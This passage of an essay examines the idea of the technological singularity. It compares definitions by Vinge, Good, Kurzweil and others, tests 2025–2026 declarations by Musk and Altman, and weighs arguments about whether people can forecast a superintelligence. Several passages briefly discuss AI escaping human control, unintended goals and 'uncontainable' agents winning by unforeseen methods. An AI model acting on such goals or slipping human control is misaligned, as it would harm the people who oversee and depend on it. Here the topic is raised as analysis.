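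Kurzweil also differs from Vinge and Good in who becomes superintelligent. Eden separates singularities in which machines surpass people from those in which people merge with technology, and uses Kurzweil as an example of the merger. He describes the machine version as often dystopian and the merger as usually utopian. People who argue about whether "the singularity" would be good may therefore be talking about different events.

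Other writers keep unpredictability but weaken it. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes "inherent unpredictability" in its definition, but also argues that people can reasonably expect profound changes without being able to say what those changes will be.

The table shows which claims each writer makes. "Absent" means only that the writer's account omits the claim, and the writer might still accept it.

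| Writer | Accelerating or very fast progress | Superintelligence | Nobody can forecast what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam, on von Neumann | Yes | Absent | Absent |
| Good | Yes, in machine intelligence | Yes | Absent |
| Vinge | Yes | Yes | Yes, in stronger and weaker wordings |
| Kurzweil | Yes, along exponential trends | Yes, through people merging with machines | Mostly dropped |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, once minds improve minds | Yes | Absent |
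| Eden | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of "discontinuity" |
| Chaisson | Yes | Yes | Absent, and he rejects a unique break in history |

### Cases in which only some of the claims hold

Bostrom described a case in which engineers learn to build almost anything molecule by molecule before anyone builds a superintelligence. He expected progress in that case to be very fast by today's standards, but he did not think there would be a singularity, because people would still face huge problems in designing complex machines and medical instruments.

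Sandberg argues that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if minds can be copied, as an AI could be. Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI that is exactly as good as a competent engineer. The company would get a great deal done, but no copy would be better than the best humans. Someone could reply that the copies together form one superintelligent mind, much as Vinge thought a computer network might. Whether superintelligence has arrived would then depend on what counts as one mind.

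Superintelligence could also arrive without any acceleration. In the model that Sandberg calls "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If nearly all people score between 90 and 110 on some scale, a machine that starts at zero and gains two points a year will spend 45 years below almost everyone, then overtake almost everyone in the next ten. Sandberg suggests that people notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. They might therefore report a sudden leap even though the machine improved at a constant rate.

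A superintelligence also would not necessarily change society quickly. Suppose the only one in existence is in a single laboratory and costs so much to run that it answers one question a week. Even if one answer is the formula for an excellent heart drug, doctors still have to wait five years to find out whether patients on it live five years longer. Factories then have to make the drug, and hospitals have to learn to use it. A superintelligence might find ways around some of these delays, but how many depends on how much of the waiting comes from a lack of intelligence and how much comes from the pace of biology, limited money and slow committees.

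A society can also be hard to forecast without fast progress or superintelligence. Weather involves neither, yet it has a prediction horizon in a more modest sense than Sandberg's. Beyond about two weeks, a forecast for a particular day is hardly more accurate than the average for that time of year.

A society's future can be unpredictable even when its technology is not changing. Suppose a kingdom's technology has stayed the same for a century, and two heirs with equally strong armies claim the throne. Each would impose a different religion and different laws. Nobody can say which religion and laws the kingdom will have in ten years, because either heir could win. So if we cannot predict what society will be like in 2040, that is little reason to conclude that superintelligence is coming.

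These cases show that none of the claims logically implies another. They may go together in practice, but anyone who relies on a link between them needs to argue for it. For example, a superintelligence cheap enough to run in a million copies would probably speed up research, and faster change would give forecasters less time to correct their mistakes.

### Declarations that the singularity has begun

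Since 2025 the heads of several AI companies have announced that the singularity is near or has started. On 23 February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, posted, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, he means the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Klainerman instead takes the event horizon to mean a system that can improve itself autonomously. A machine might do either without the other. It is hard to see what could count against the post, because it includes no date or measure of intelligence, and being "on" the horizon leaves open when, or whether, it will be crossed.

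Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, went further in June 2025 in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". If he meant that nobody can see what comes next, he could have stopped there. Instead he made a series of forecasts:

- In 2026, systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive.
- In 2027, robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive.
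- By 2030, one person would be able to get much more done than in 2020, to a striking degree.
- In the 2030s, intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant", but people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

Altman did not write that discoveries were hard even to imagine until he reached 2035, and he then offered some guesses, including the start of space colonisation. He claimed that progress would keep accelerating. He called superintelligence close, not already here. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit" along "one smooth curve", which leaves little room for the unpredictability claim.

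The remaining claim in the event horizon metaphor is that humanity has passed a point of no return, after which people can no longer stop or reverse the process. This is separate from whether they can foresee it. Evidence could count against this claim. If governments shut down the development of advanced AI and it stayed shut down, that would show humanity had not passed a point of no return in June 2025.

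The claim that "the takeoff has started" is harder to test. Altman supported it by saying that researchers were using AI to do AI research faster. He conceded that this was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code without help and called it a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2025) nevertheless described his event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was unimpressed by that kind of evidence, saying in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people have used tools to make better tools since they worked with flint.

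Crowcroft also mentioned a more definite threshold, the point at which improvements in AI come mainly from AI systems that code and optimise themselves. He thought it was slowly arriving. A laboratory could at least try to estimate what share of its improvements came about this way. Klainerman sets a higher threshold, a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, and says that neither AlphaZero nor the Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to it. AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own coding software and tests the changes. The claim that AI now improves itself may therefore be true already or a long way off, depending on which kind of self-improvement the speaker means.

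Altman's forecasts have dates, but their loose wording makes them hard to check. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. If the proof is correct, many people would call it a novel insight. Klainerman accepts that many of the recent AI proofs are correct but denies that they show an ability to invent new concepts and theories. Altman could therefore claim that his forecast for 2026 had succeeded, and Klainerman could deny it, even if both agreed that the proof was correct.

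The forecast for 2027 has the opposite problem, because the word "may" makes it almost impossible to get wrong. Robots were already welding cars in 2025, so it also needs a narrower meaning to count as a forecast. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports a much bolder version that Altman didn't write, in which such robots would be commonplace by 2027. That version would be a better test.

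More announcements followed in 2026, but their order does not suggest a shared threshold. In February, a year after placing humanity on the event horizon, Musk called a new social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of the "foothills of the singularity". By July, Musk was saying that it had arrived, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

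Later that month Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." Journalists had to supply the definition, and they gave different ones. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described it as the point at which the technology can improve itself. Live Science described it as the point beyond which humans cannot predict how the technology will advance, and The Week as the point at which humankind can no longer keep up with its improvement. These are separate claims, and evidence against one would not refute the other two.

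According to The Indian Express, Altman also said on the podcast that there had been no single tipping point and that humanity was in a decisive period in which the curve could go "one way or another". This is difficult to reconcile with his essay. If the curve can still go either way, humanity has not passed a point of no return, at least in terms of direction.

Bostrom returned to the black hole to explain why people might not notice the moment. In an interview quoted by The Week, he said that someone falling into a black hole glides over the event horizon while everything seems the same as before. The comparison is incomplete, because physicists can calculate the size of a black hole's horizon from its mass, but nobody has a formula for locating a society's event horizon. If crossing it would also feel like nothing, no observation at the time could count against a claim that humanity has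 crossed it.

A sense that the present is a turning point doesn't help either. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat. If an ability starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 after ten years and about a million after twenty. At both dates, people would see that the value was about a thousand times smaller ten years earlier and would be about a thousand times larger ten years later. Each generation could feel, with equal reason, that it lived at the critical moment. Altman made the same observation in his essay, though he did not treat it as a reason for doubt.

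In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, tries to test the declarations that the singularity has arrived. He complains that, as far as he knows, nobody making them has defined the term, so he goes through several definitions. He argues that AI's growth is not beyond human control, because people can still switch the systems off, and that people have not merged with AI, which is what Kurzweil means by the singularity. He also doesn't think people have lost the ability to look ahead. For Good's idea of a machine far beyond any human, he uses ten difficult tasks from a bet he had made about AI and judges that current systems can do at most two.

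This method is sensible, and it shows that critics can test the declarations once someone defines them. Some of the evidence is weaker than Marcus suggests. He notes that companies have quietly rehired people they had replaced with AI, which counts against claims about the economy but is little evidence of whether AI research has sped up. He also made his count in the summer of 2026, before OpenAI's mathematical announcements that autumn, so it may need updating.

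Musk made a more definite claim on 22 November 2026, when he posted that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claimed proof as still unverified. Even a correct proof would show great ability in only one field.

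The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Musk could answer that driving isn't an intellectual task in the sense he meant. But Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence, so nobody can tell which system to test or what to test it on.

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, also reacted to the claimed proof. He wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", but did not use the word "singularity" in the remarks that Common Dreams quotes. He said that AI could soon contribute more to progress than people do in nearly every field, that coming models could automate AI research, and that humanity might lose control of them. A reader can ask for evidence of each claim separately. The words "could" and "soon" make the claims hard to refute, but the first would become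 a prediction if Wang added a date and a way of measuring each field's progress.

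## Can a less intelligent mind forecast a more intelligent one?

The main argument for the unpredictability claim relies on the difference between minds. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After superintelligence arrives, its choices will largely determine what happens to society.
2. A less intelligent mind cannot work out what a more intelligent one will choose.
3. So people living before superintelligence cannot forecast society after it.

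Some critics doubt that superintelligence would determine so much. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collects comments on Vinge's idea, along with his replies. In one comment, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that very intelligent beings may not want to rule, noting that Richard Feynman never ran for president. He added that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, and that superintelligent machines might similarly want things people do not use, in which case much of human life could go on as before. Vinge suggested that such machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, but he feared that "second and third rate superhumans" would stay behind with us.

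The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation to change the world, and would mostly have to work at their pace. These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence would determine everything, but they do little to help a forecaster who cannot tell whether it will. Most of the dispute has been about whether a less intelligent mind can anticipate a more intelligent one.

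### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge supported the premise about minds by comparing people with animals. In his favourite example, a time machine brings Mark Twain, who died in 1910, into the twenty-first century. Vinge thought that someone could explain our world to Twain in a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Past inventions had consequences that people did not expect but could understand. Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence would create a world we could no more understand than a goldfish can understand ours.

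The comparison is about understanding, but the argument depends on a premise about forecasting. Twain could have understood antibiotics once someone explained them, but that doesn't mean he could have forecast them in 1900. A mind can also forecast things it doesn't understand. A goldfish that swims to the surface when its owner approaches can predict fairly well when food will arrive, although it has no idea what an owner is or why the owner feeds it.

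### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to prove the premise without an analogy to animals. In *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), he starts by assuming that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the assumption must be false.

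This conclusion is narrow because Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. He accepts that people may still do better than chance. Suppose a chess spectator has a 90% chance of guessing each of a grandmaster's moves, and each guess is independent. Her chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, even though she can predict most of the moves.

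The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a mind's decisions must be as intelligent as that mind. But a patient person with no talent for chess could predict every move of a chess program that uses no random numbers by working through its instructions with pencil and paper. Yampolskiy could reply that the intelligence is then in the instructions. That is reasonable, but it limits the proof to people who don't have the instructions. People living before a superintelligence exists would not have its instructions, so this exception would be of little help to them.

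A more serious problem is that nobody can predict every decision of an equally intelligent neighbour either. If forecasting a society required predicting every decision in it, nobody could forecast any society, even one without superintelligence. Yet traffic engineers forecast rush hour without knowing where any particular driver is going.

Yampolskiy describes a similar result about cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of them, the only way to find out exactly what the cells will do is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a simpler automaton, which left out the details, could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some such systems. But this doesn't show that people could do the same for a superintelligence. Traffic is easy to forecast partly because thousands of separate decisions average out, which wouldn't happen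 if one superintelligence made a single decision for a whole city.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will, for example, produce a specific output. This has little to do with differences in intelligence, because a superintelligent computer examining very simple programs would face the same limit. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about a particular program.

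### Predicting the result of a chess game

Yudkowsky argued that people can often predict what an intelligent agent will achieve without predicting how. In a 2008 essay that Yampolskiy quotes, he described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". If you play chess against a grandmaster, you can't predict his moves, but you can be fairly sure you will lose.

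The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is d points higher than her opponent's, her expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If the players' ratings are equal, d is 0 and 10^0 is 1, so E is 1/2. With a 400-point advantage, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With an 800-point advantage, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and E is about 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula gives no information about the moves.

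As the skill gap between the players widens, the weaker one may find the stronger one's moves harder to guess, but the result becomes easier to forecast. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. This may be right for moves, but it is wrong for results, since players expect to lose to someone rated 800 points higher.

Forecasting that the more capable side will win depends on a large difference in ability. Yampolskiy writes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know what it would do on each turn and could predict only that it would try to win, "and win it did". This slightly overstates its success, because Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against Garry Kasparov before winning the rematch in 1997. The two were close enough in strength that neither the moves nor the result was easy to predict.

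### Where the chess comparison breaks down

In chess, people normally know that both players want to win. But a grandmaster who has decided to let his young daughter win will almost certainly lose, and the Elo formula will be badly wrong about the result. His skill makes the forecast worse because it helps him lose on purpose. Similarly, if people are wrong about a superintelligence's goal, their confidence in its abilities could make them confident in the wrong forecast.

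Elo ratings also come from the results of earlier games, so someone who has never played has no rating. The first superintelligence would likewise have no past results. Forecasters would have to judge its abilities in some other way, and they might not know which tasks it was good at.

A chess player cannot change the rules, so some forecasts hold at any level of skill. For example, a lone king can never deliver checkmate. People also know some of the rules of the physical world, but probably not all of the useful ones. Contributors to Arbital, a reference website on AI safety, call an agent "strongly cognitively uncontainable" if it can win with methods that we could not recognise as successful in advance, because they depend on facts we do not know. A tenth-century general shown the wiring diagram of a radio would not have seen that it could help him coordinate his cavalry. According to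 Yampolskiy, people who think superintelligence would be uncontainable in this sense argue that people in the tenth century could not anticipate the methods of the twentieth, and that we have no reason to think ours is the first generation to know the true laws of nature.

Another difference is that chess players care about the result, while people forecasting changes in society often care about side effects too. Suppose a superintelligence sets out to end malaria. A forecaster who knows its goal and trusts its ability can predict that malaria will end. But she can't tell whether the superintelligence will use a vaccine, drain every wetland or wipe out all mosquitoes, even though the choice of method would matter to people living near a wetland.

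Yampolskiy's survey includes two partial answers to the problem of unknown goals. One is that most goals require some of the same things. If we found an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, the Arbital contributors argue, we could infer that it carried energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. We might similarly expect a superintelligence to acquire energy, whatever it wanted. Yampolskiy goes further and says that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on such intermediate goals. That seems too strong, since an agent's goal might include using very little energy.

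The other answer is to inspect the system's design. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote that we cannot predict a smarter agent's exact actions, but we may be able to predict the consequences of running it from its design. We could then choose among consequences by choosing among designs. Similarly, a parent who picks a babysitter doesn't know what she will do at every moment but has reasons to expect that the children will be alive when he gets home. How well this works for AI depends on whether developers can tell from the design what the system will try to do.

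### Hanson's objection to the goldfish

Hanson thought the goldfish comparison relied on a mistaken picture of intelligence, in which creatures are ranked from least to most intelligent and none can understand those ranked far above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly, so a superintelligence need not differ from us in kind, the way we differ from goldfish.

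Hanson drew on theories of language, logic and computation, which sharply separate general systems from restricted ones. A restricted system can do only certain tasks, perhaps very well, while a general system can express a wide range of claims and, given enough time, compute a huge range of results. He noted that even quite stupid computer programs could deal with almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail. Understanding a superior mind might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not learn them. His example was quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious work.

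This is a strong objection to the claim that a superintelligence would be beyond all human understanding, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody can forecast what it will do. A person with enough paper could in principle carry out any calculation that a computer can. But at one step a second, she would need about 32 years to do what a computer running at a billion steps a second does in one second. She might understand every step and still finish too late for the answer to be useful.

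Hanson also argued that humanity is not bound by the limits of one person, because groups already understand and manage things that no single member could. In the mailing-list discussion that followed, collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan suggested that companies were already superintelligences of a sort. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747, yet companies can build one. Yampolskiy's proof compares a superintelligence only with individuals, so a large group might be able to predict more than he allows.

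If Sullivan is right, people have some practice at forecasting agents more capable than themselves. An investor can predict that Boeing will keep trying to sell aircraft, even though she can't predict its every decision. She can do so because the people who run companies have familiar motives, and because laws and customers limit what they can do. She would have less basis for predicting what an AI with unfamiliar motives would do.

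Hanson expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stop at Vinge's opaque wall. The argument that a less intelligent mind can't forecast a more intelligent one supports a fog better than a wall. The first machine to surpass the best human minds might surpass them only slightly, and it would then be only slightly harder to predict than they are. The argument would support a wall only if the gap in intelligence grew very quickly.

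Hal Finney, a programmer, made a related point in the mailing-list discussion by asking what insects can predict about people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps protect them from people who try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around people for a very long time. None of these insects understands people in our sense, but their instincts contain a crude model of the world that covers what matters to them. Finney concluded that we might predict some simple things about a superintelligence without being able to follow its thoughts.

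But Finney's insects had many generations to adapt, and the ones with the wrong instincts died. The dodo, a less encouraging example, had lived on Mauritius without natural predators. It did not fear the sailors who arrived around 1600, and it was extinct within a century. People would have as little experience of superintelligence as the dodo had of sailors, although unlike the dodo, they can consider the danger beforehand.

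### Nielsen's unequal probabilities

Nielsen argued that Vinge set too high a standard for prediction. An event is partly predictable if we have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very probable. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions of this kind about a world with a dominant AI, even though they might be much less reliable than today's.

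The outcomes that a forecaster calls likely should happen more often than the ones she calls unlikely. Assigning unequal probabilities is not enough, since someone who reads tea leaves does that too. But Nielsen is right that certainty is the wrong standard, because few forecasts about present-day politics would meet it.

Nielsen suggested starting with what cannot happen. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past. There is no evidence that this is possible, so Nielsen inferred that even a dominant AI very likely could not do it. He also gave the example of Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently. A superintelligence could solve small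 cases, but larger ones would quickly require more time or memory than it had.

People can also discover new limits without new physics. In 1982, two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states, although the facts they needed had been available since the 1920s. Nielsen took this as a sign that researchers could learn much more about the limits of future technology before anyone builds it.

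Nielsen acknowledged that such limits were "arguably not so interesting". We can't infer much about whether people will have jobs from the fact that no machine will send messages faster than light. He was not sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, because these are already hard to forecast. His objection therefore barely weakens the narrower claim that nobody can forecast how people will live after superintelligence.

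### Bostrom on values and competition

Bostrom's forecasts were more informative than Nielsen's, but also riskier. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This contradicted Vinge's suggestion, in an interview with Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, that the singularity might explain why we have not met any aliens, because their civilisations may have become so weird that "there's no way to interact with them".

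We already have a little evidence about Bostrom's forecast. If a superintelligence had arisen long ago in a nearby part of the galaxy and behaved as he expected, it should have reached us by now. None has, so either none arose there or at least one behaved differently. We can't tell which, but this shows that people can check some consequences of a forecast about superintelligence before building one.

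Bostrom's other forecasts depend on how many superintelligences there are. If many independent ones compete, he argued, we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. For example, an agent that regularly wasted its resources would tend to lose them to others. If there is only one, or if they all share the same values, those values will determine what the world looks like, because advanced technology will let them arrange it as they wish. People could then forecast the outcome by working out what the superintelligence's creators would want.

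Bostrom compared the possible futures to railway tracks. Each track leads to the state of the world that best satisfies some value, and once events are on a track they continue to its end. He thought there might be fairly few plausible values, and therefore fairly few destinations. Even if we knew the value, we might not be able to work out the details. If a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure in the universe, we would not know what arrangement of matter would do that, or what such extreme pleasure would feel like. Bostrom said that in this sense we might be like goldfish, but we could still predict many aspects of the superintelligence's behaviour.

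Much of this depends on Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence will have the values of its creators unless they make a serious mistake. In *Superintelligence*, he later treated giving a machine the intended values as a hard, unsolved problem. If mistakes are likely, a forecaster needs to know which mistake the creators will make as well as what they want, and many more outcomes are possible. His own example of an unintended value was a superintelligence that turned the matter of the universe into park benches.

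Bostrom also argued that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we could not tell whether any action made a good outcome more or less likely. This is a problem for anyone who says that the future is unknowable and also gives advice about it. It does not prove that the future is predictable, since a belief can be discouraging and still be true. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge asked whether people could guide events so as to survive. That question makes sense only if people can foresee that some actions now would improve the odds.

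### Vinge's reply

Vinge was surprised by what the commentators criticised. In his earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with a mind equal to a human's, but the commentators in 1998 more often doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He answered by reducing his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

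He called this the "mild form" of his claim and thought it was still very credible. He said he had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. That is very different from the "impenetrable" transition of his 1983 column, because somebody might be able to supply the more complicated description.

Vinge did not entirely give up the stronger claim. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but defended the claim as an intuition supported by several points. He apologised that some of these points assumed superhuman minds would resemble distributed computer systems, in which many machines work together. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He thought the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have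 extraordinarily good intuition because of all the work going on beneath it.

Such a mind would be easier to imagine, but not necessarily easier to forecast. For example, the head of a large company may base her decisions on reports from thousands of staff. Someone equally clever who has not seen the reports may understand exactly how she thinks and still fail to guess her decisions.

Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, people might be able to attain any goal they could state and whose success they could measure objectively. But he conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain.

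The milder wording mostly satisfied Hanson, who wrote that it was hard to object to much in it. He also accepted that future minds might have radically different "styles of cognition". The remaining disagreement was about how soon and how quickly all this would happen. Vinge said he still liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and that it was "a matter of life and death" that people did so if the transition was slow.

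Vinge nevertheless returned to the stronger wording a few years later, when he told *Strange Horizons* that the world after the singularity would be intrinsically unknowable. In the magazine *Reason*, he called events beyond it "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death, he used the goldfish comparison again and said that he probably believed in the event horizon more strongly than most people did.

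In the same interview, though, he said that this might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way. He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had objected to the word "singularity" in 1982 for this reason. Moravec said that he intended "to ride that curve" himself, and that the transition would seem smooth and intelligible to him. This may be true of people whose minds improve during the transition, but it doesn't help anyone forecast it now, before their minds have improved.

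### What remains of the argument

Vinge's milder claim seems likely, but it doesn't imply that forecasts will fail. It is also very plausible that we cannot predict all of a more intelligent mind's choices, just as we cannot predict all of our neighbours'.

The argument is strongest when a forecast depends on a particular choice by one powerful agent whose goals nobody knows. Suppose that in 2040 a government builds a superintelligence and asks it to make electricity as cheap as possible. If the system has that goal and is good at achieving it, a person today can forecast that electricity will become cheaper and that it won't come from a perpetual motion machine. She can't forecast which technology the system will choose, or what will happen to the towns around the old power stations. If the system has a different goal that its builders did not intend, even the forecast of cheaper electricity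 may be wrong, and only the one about perpetual motion is safe.

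## Can a society forecast its own discoveries?

People would have trouble forecasting their future even if superintelligence never arrived. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper claimed to prove that nobody can predict the course of history, because nobody can predict what people will discover. Another argument is that forecasts go out of date sooner when society changes faster. Neither argument depends on a gap in intelligence, so both could succeed even if the comparison with goldfish fails.

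### Popper on future knowledge

Popper used "historicism" for theories that claim to find laws of historical development and to foretell the next stage from them. Marx's theory was his main example. He had first criticised historicism as a method that bears no fruit, and he later claimed to have refuted it by logic alone. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out his argument:

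1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. So historicism collapses.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the first three steps with the case of Thomas Malthus. Malthus expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. He could not take into account what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births, and the disaster did not come.

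The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed Popper's book in Partisan Review (1959), found the argument inconclusive because of its first step. He agreed that knowledge had influenced history, but only when it matched the "needs and capabilities of society". Those needs and capabilities appear as trends, which forecasters can project. Some cases fit his view. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a ball that spun by steam power, and no industrial revolution followed. But nuclear fission fits his view badly. In 1937 a student of military needs could have forecast that governments would want a more powerful bomb. He could not have known that uranium would provide one, because nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Marcuse's objection doesn't refute Popper's first step, because social needs help to determine which discoveries matter but not which are possible.

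Popper's second step is weaker. He thought it obvious that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". McDonough quotes the sentence with "know" instead of "anticipate", which makes it true by definition, since anything we know today cannot be something we will know only tomorrow. That version gives no information about the future. Popper's own wording makes a much bolder claim, which is often false.

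When biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, they planned to finish in about fifteen years, and in 2003 they announced that they had finished. They had forecast roughly when they would know the sequence of human DNA without knowing the sequence. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions a similar reply to Popper, that some people in the early twentieth century foresaw television although they had no idea how to build a set.

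These forecasts were possible because people could describe the discovery by what it would do. Someone who expects moving pictures in every home can consider the effects on advertising and politics without understanding the electronics. Nobody could have described X-rays this way before Wilhelm Röntgen came across them in 1895 while experimenting with electrical discharges. Superintelligence is more like television, since people define it by its abilities and not by its design. Popper's argument is therefore a weak objection to forecasts of its arrival, but a stronger one to forecasts of what it would go on to discover.

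Mises Wire objects more directly that Popper's definition of future knowledge doesn't show that the future will contain discoveries nobody expected. Suppose a professor tells a class that they are bound to get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Mises Wire accepts that the future probably will contain unexpected discoveries, because the past contained so many. That seems right, but it makes the second step a generalisation from experience, whereas Popper claimed a logical proof.

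Popper conceded that his short argument for the second step was not a proof. He said he had a formal proof elsewhere that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. An astronomer who will finish a long calculation on Friday, for example, can't write down the answer on Monday without finishing early. But a colleague with a faster computer could have the answer on Monday, so the difficulty is in predicting one's own results.

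The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Popper extended this result from single predictors to whole societies, so that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Another society can sometimes predict it, if it already has that knowledge. When an American naval expedition showed Japanese officials a small working steam railway in 1854, the Americans could have forecast much of what Japanese engineers would soon learn, because engineers elsewhere already knew it. As far as anyone knows, no more advanced society exists that could make such forecasts about humanity as a whole.

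The third step is also too strong if "the course of history" means everything important that will happen. As Mises Wire notes, people could know one future development, such as the end of capitalism, without knowing many others. Popper himself wrote that his argument still allows economists to test their theories by conditional predictions, and that it rules out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome. For example, new discoveries matter fairly little to a forecast of how many 40-year-olds Italy will have in 2050, because those people were born by 2010, but they matter much more to a forecast of what those people will do for a living.

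According to McDonough, a forecast can also fail because it becomes new knowledge that people act on. Marx published his account of the flaws in capitalism, and capitalists could read it and change their practices to prevent a revolution. A warning that AI will escape human control could prove false for the same reason, if governments believed it and acted in time.

Writers who use Popper against the singularity don't always use this argument. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), complains that futurists present exponential "laws" as science, but stresses that he is criticising the status of their predictions, not the predictions themselves. The blog post on Popper does raise the question of how Kurzweil would respond to the argument's second step. He could answer that he predicts only that engineers will find a replacement for each exhausted technology, not what the replacement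 will be. Popper's argument does not rule out that kind of forecast.

Even if every step of Popper's argument were sound, it would not support the idea of a singularity. It applies equally to 1600, 1900 and 2026, because people in any of those years would be ignorant of later discoveries that change how their descendants live. It therefore gives no reason to expect a special date after which forecasting fails. It would also apply to a superintelligence, since Popper explicitly included calculating machines. Using it to argue for a turning point would require showing that discoveries will upset forecasts much sooner than they used to.

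### If change becomes ten times faster

The argument from speed tries to show this. A forecaster's prediction horizon is the time ahead beyond which she does no better than a simple baseline, such as guessing at random or assuming that nothing will change. Assume, purely for illustration, that her forecasts stay useful through a fixed amount of social change, C, and that society changes at a steady rate, r. Her horizon, H, is then

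H = C/r.

Suppose a forecaster can see ahead through a fixed amount of change, equal to what society now undergoes in five years. At today's rate, her horizon is five years. If change becomes ten times faster, her horizon falls to half a year, and at a hundred times today's rate it is about 18 days. The horizon keeps shrinking as change speeds up, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite rate, so there is no date at which forecasting stops.

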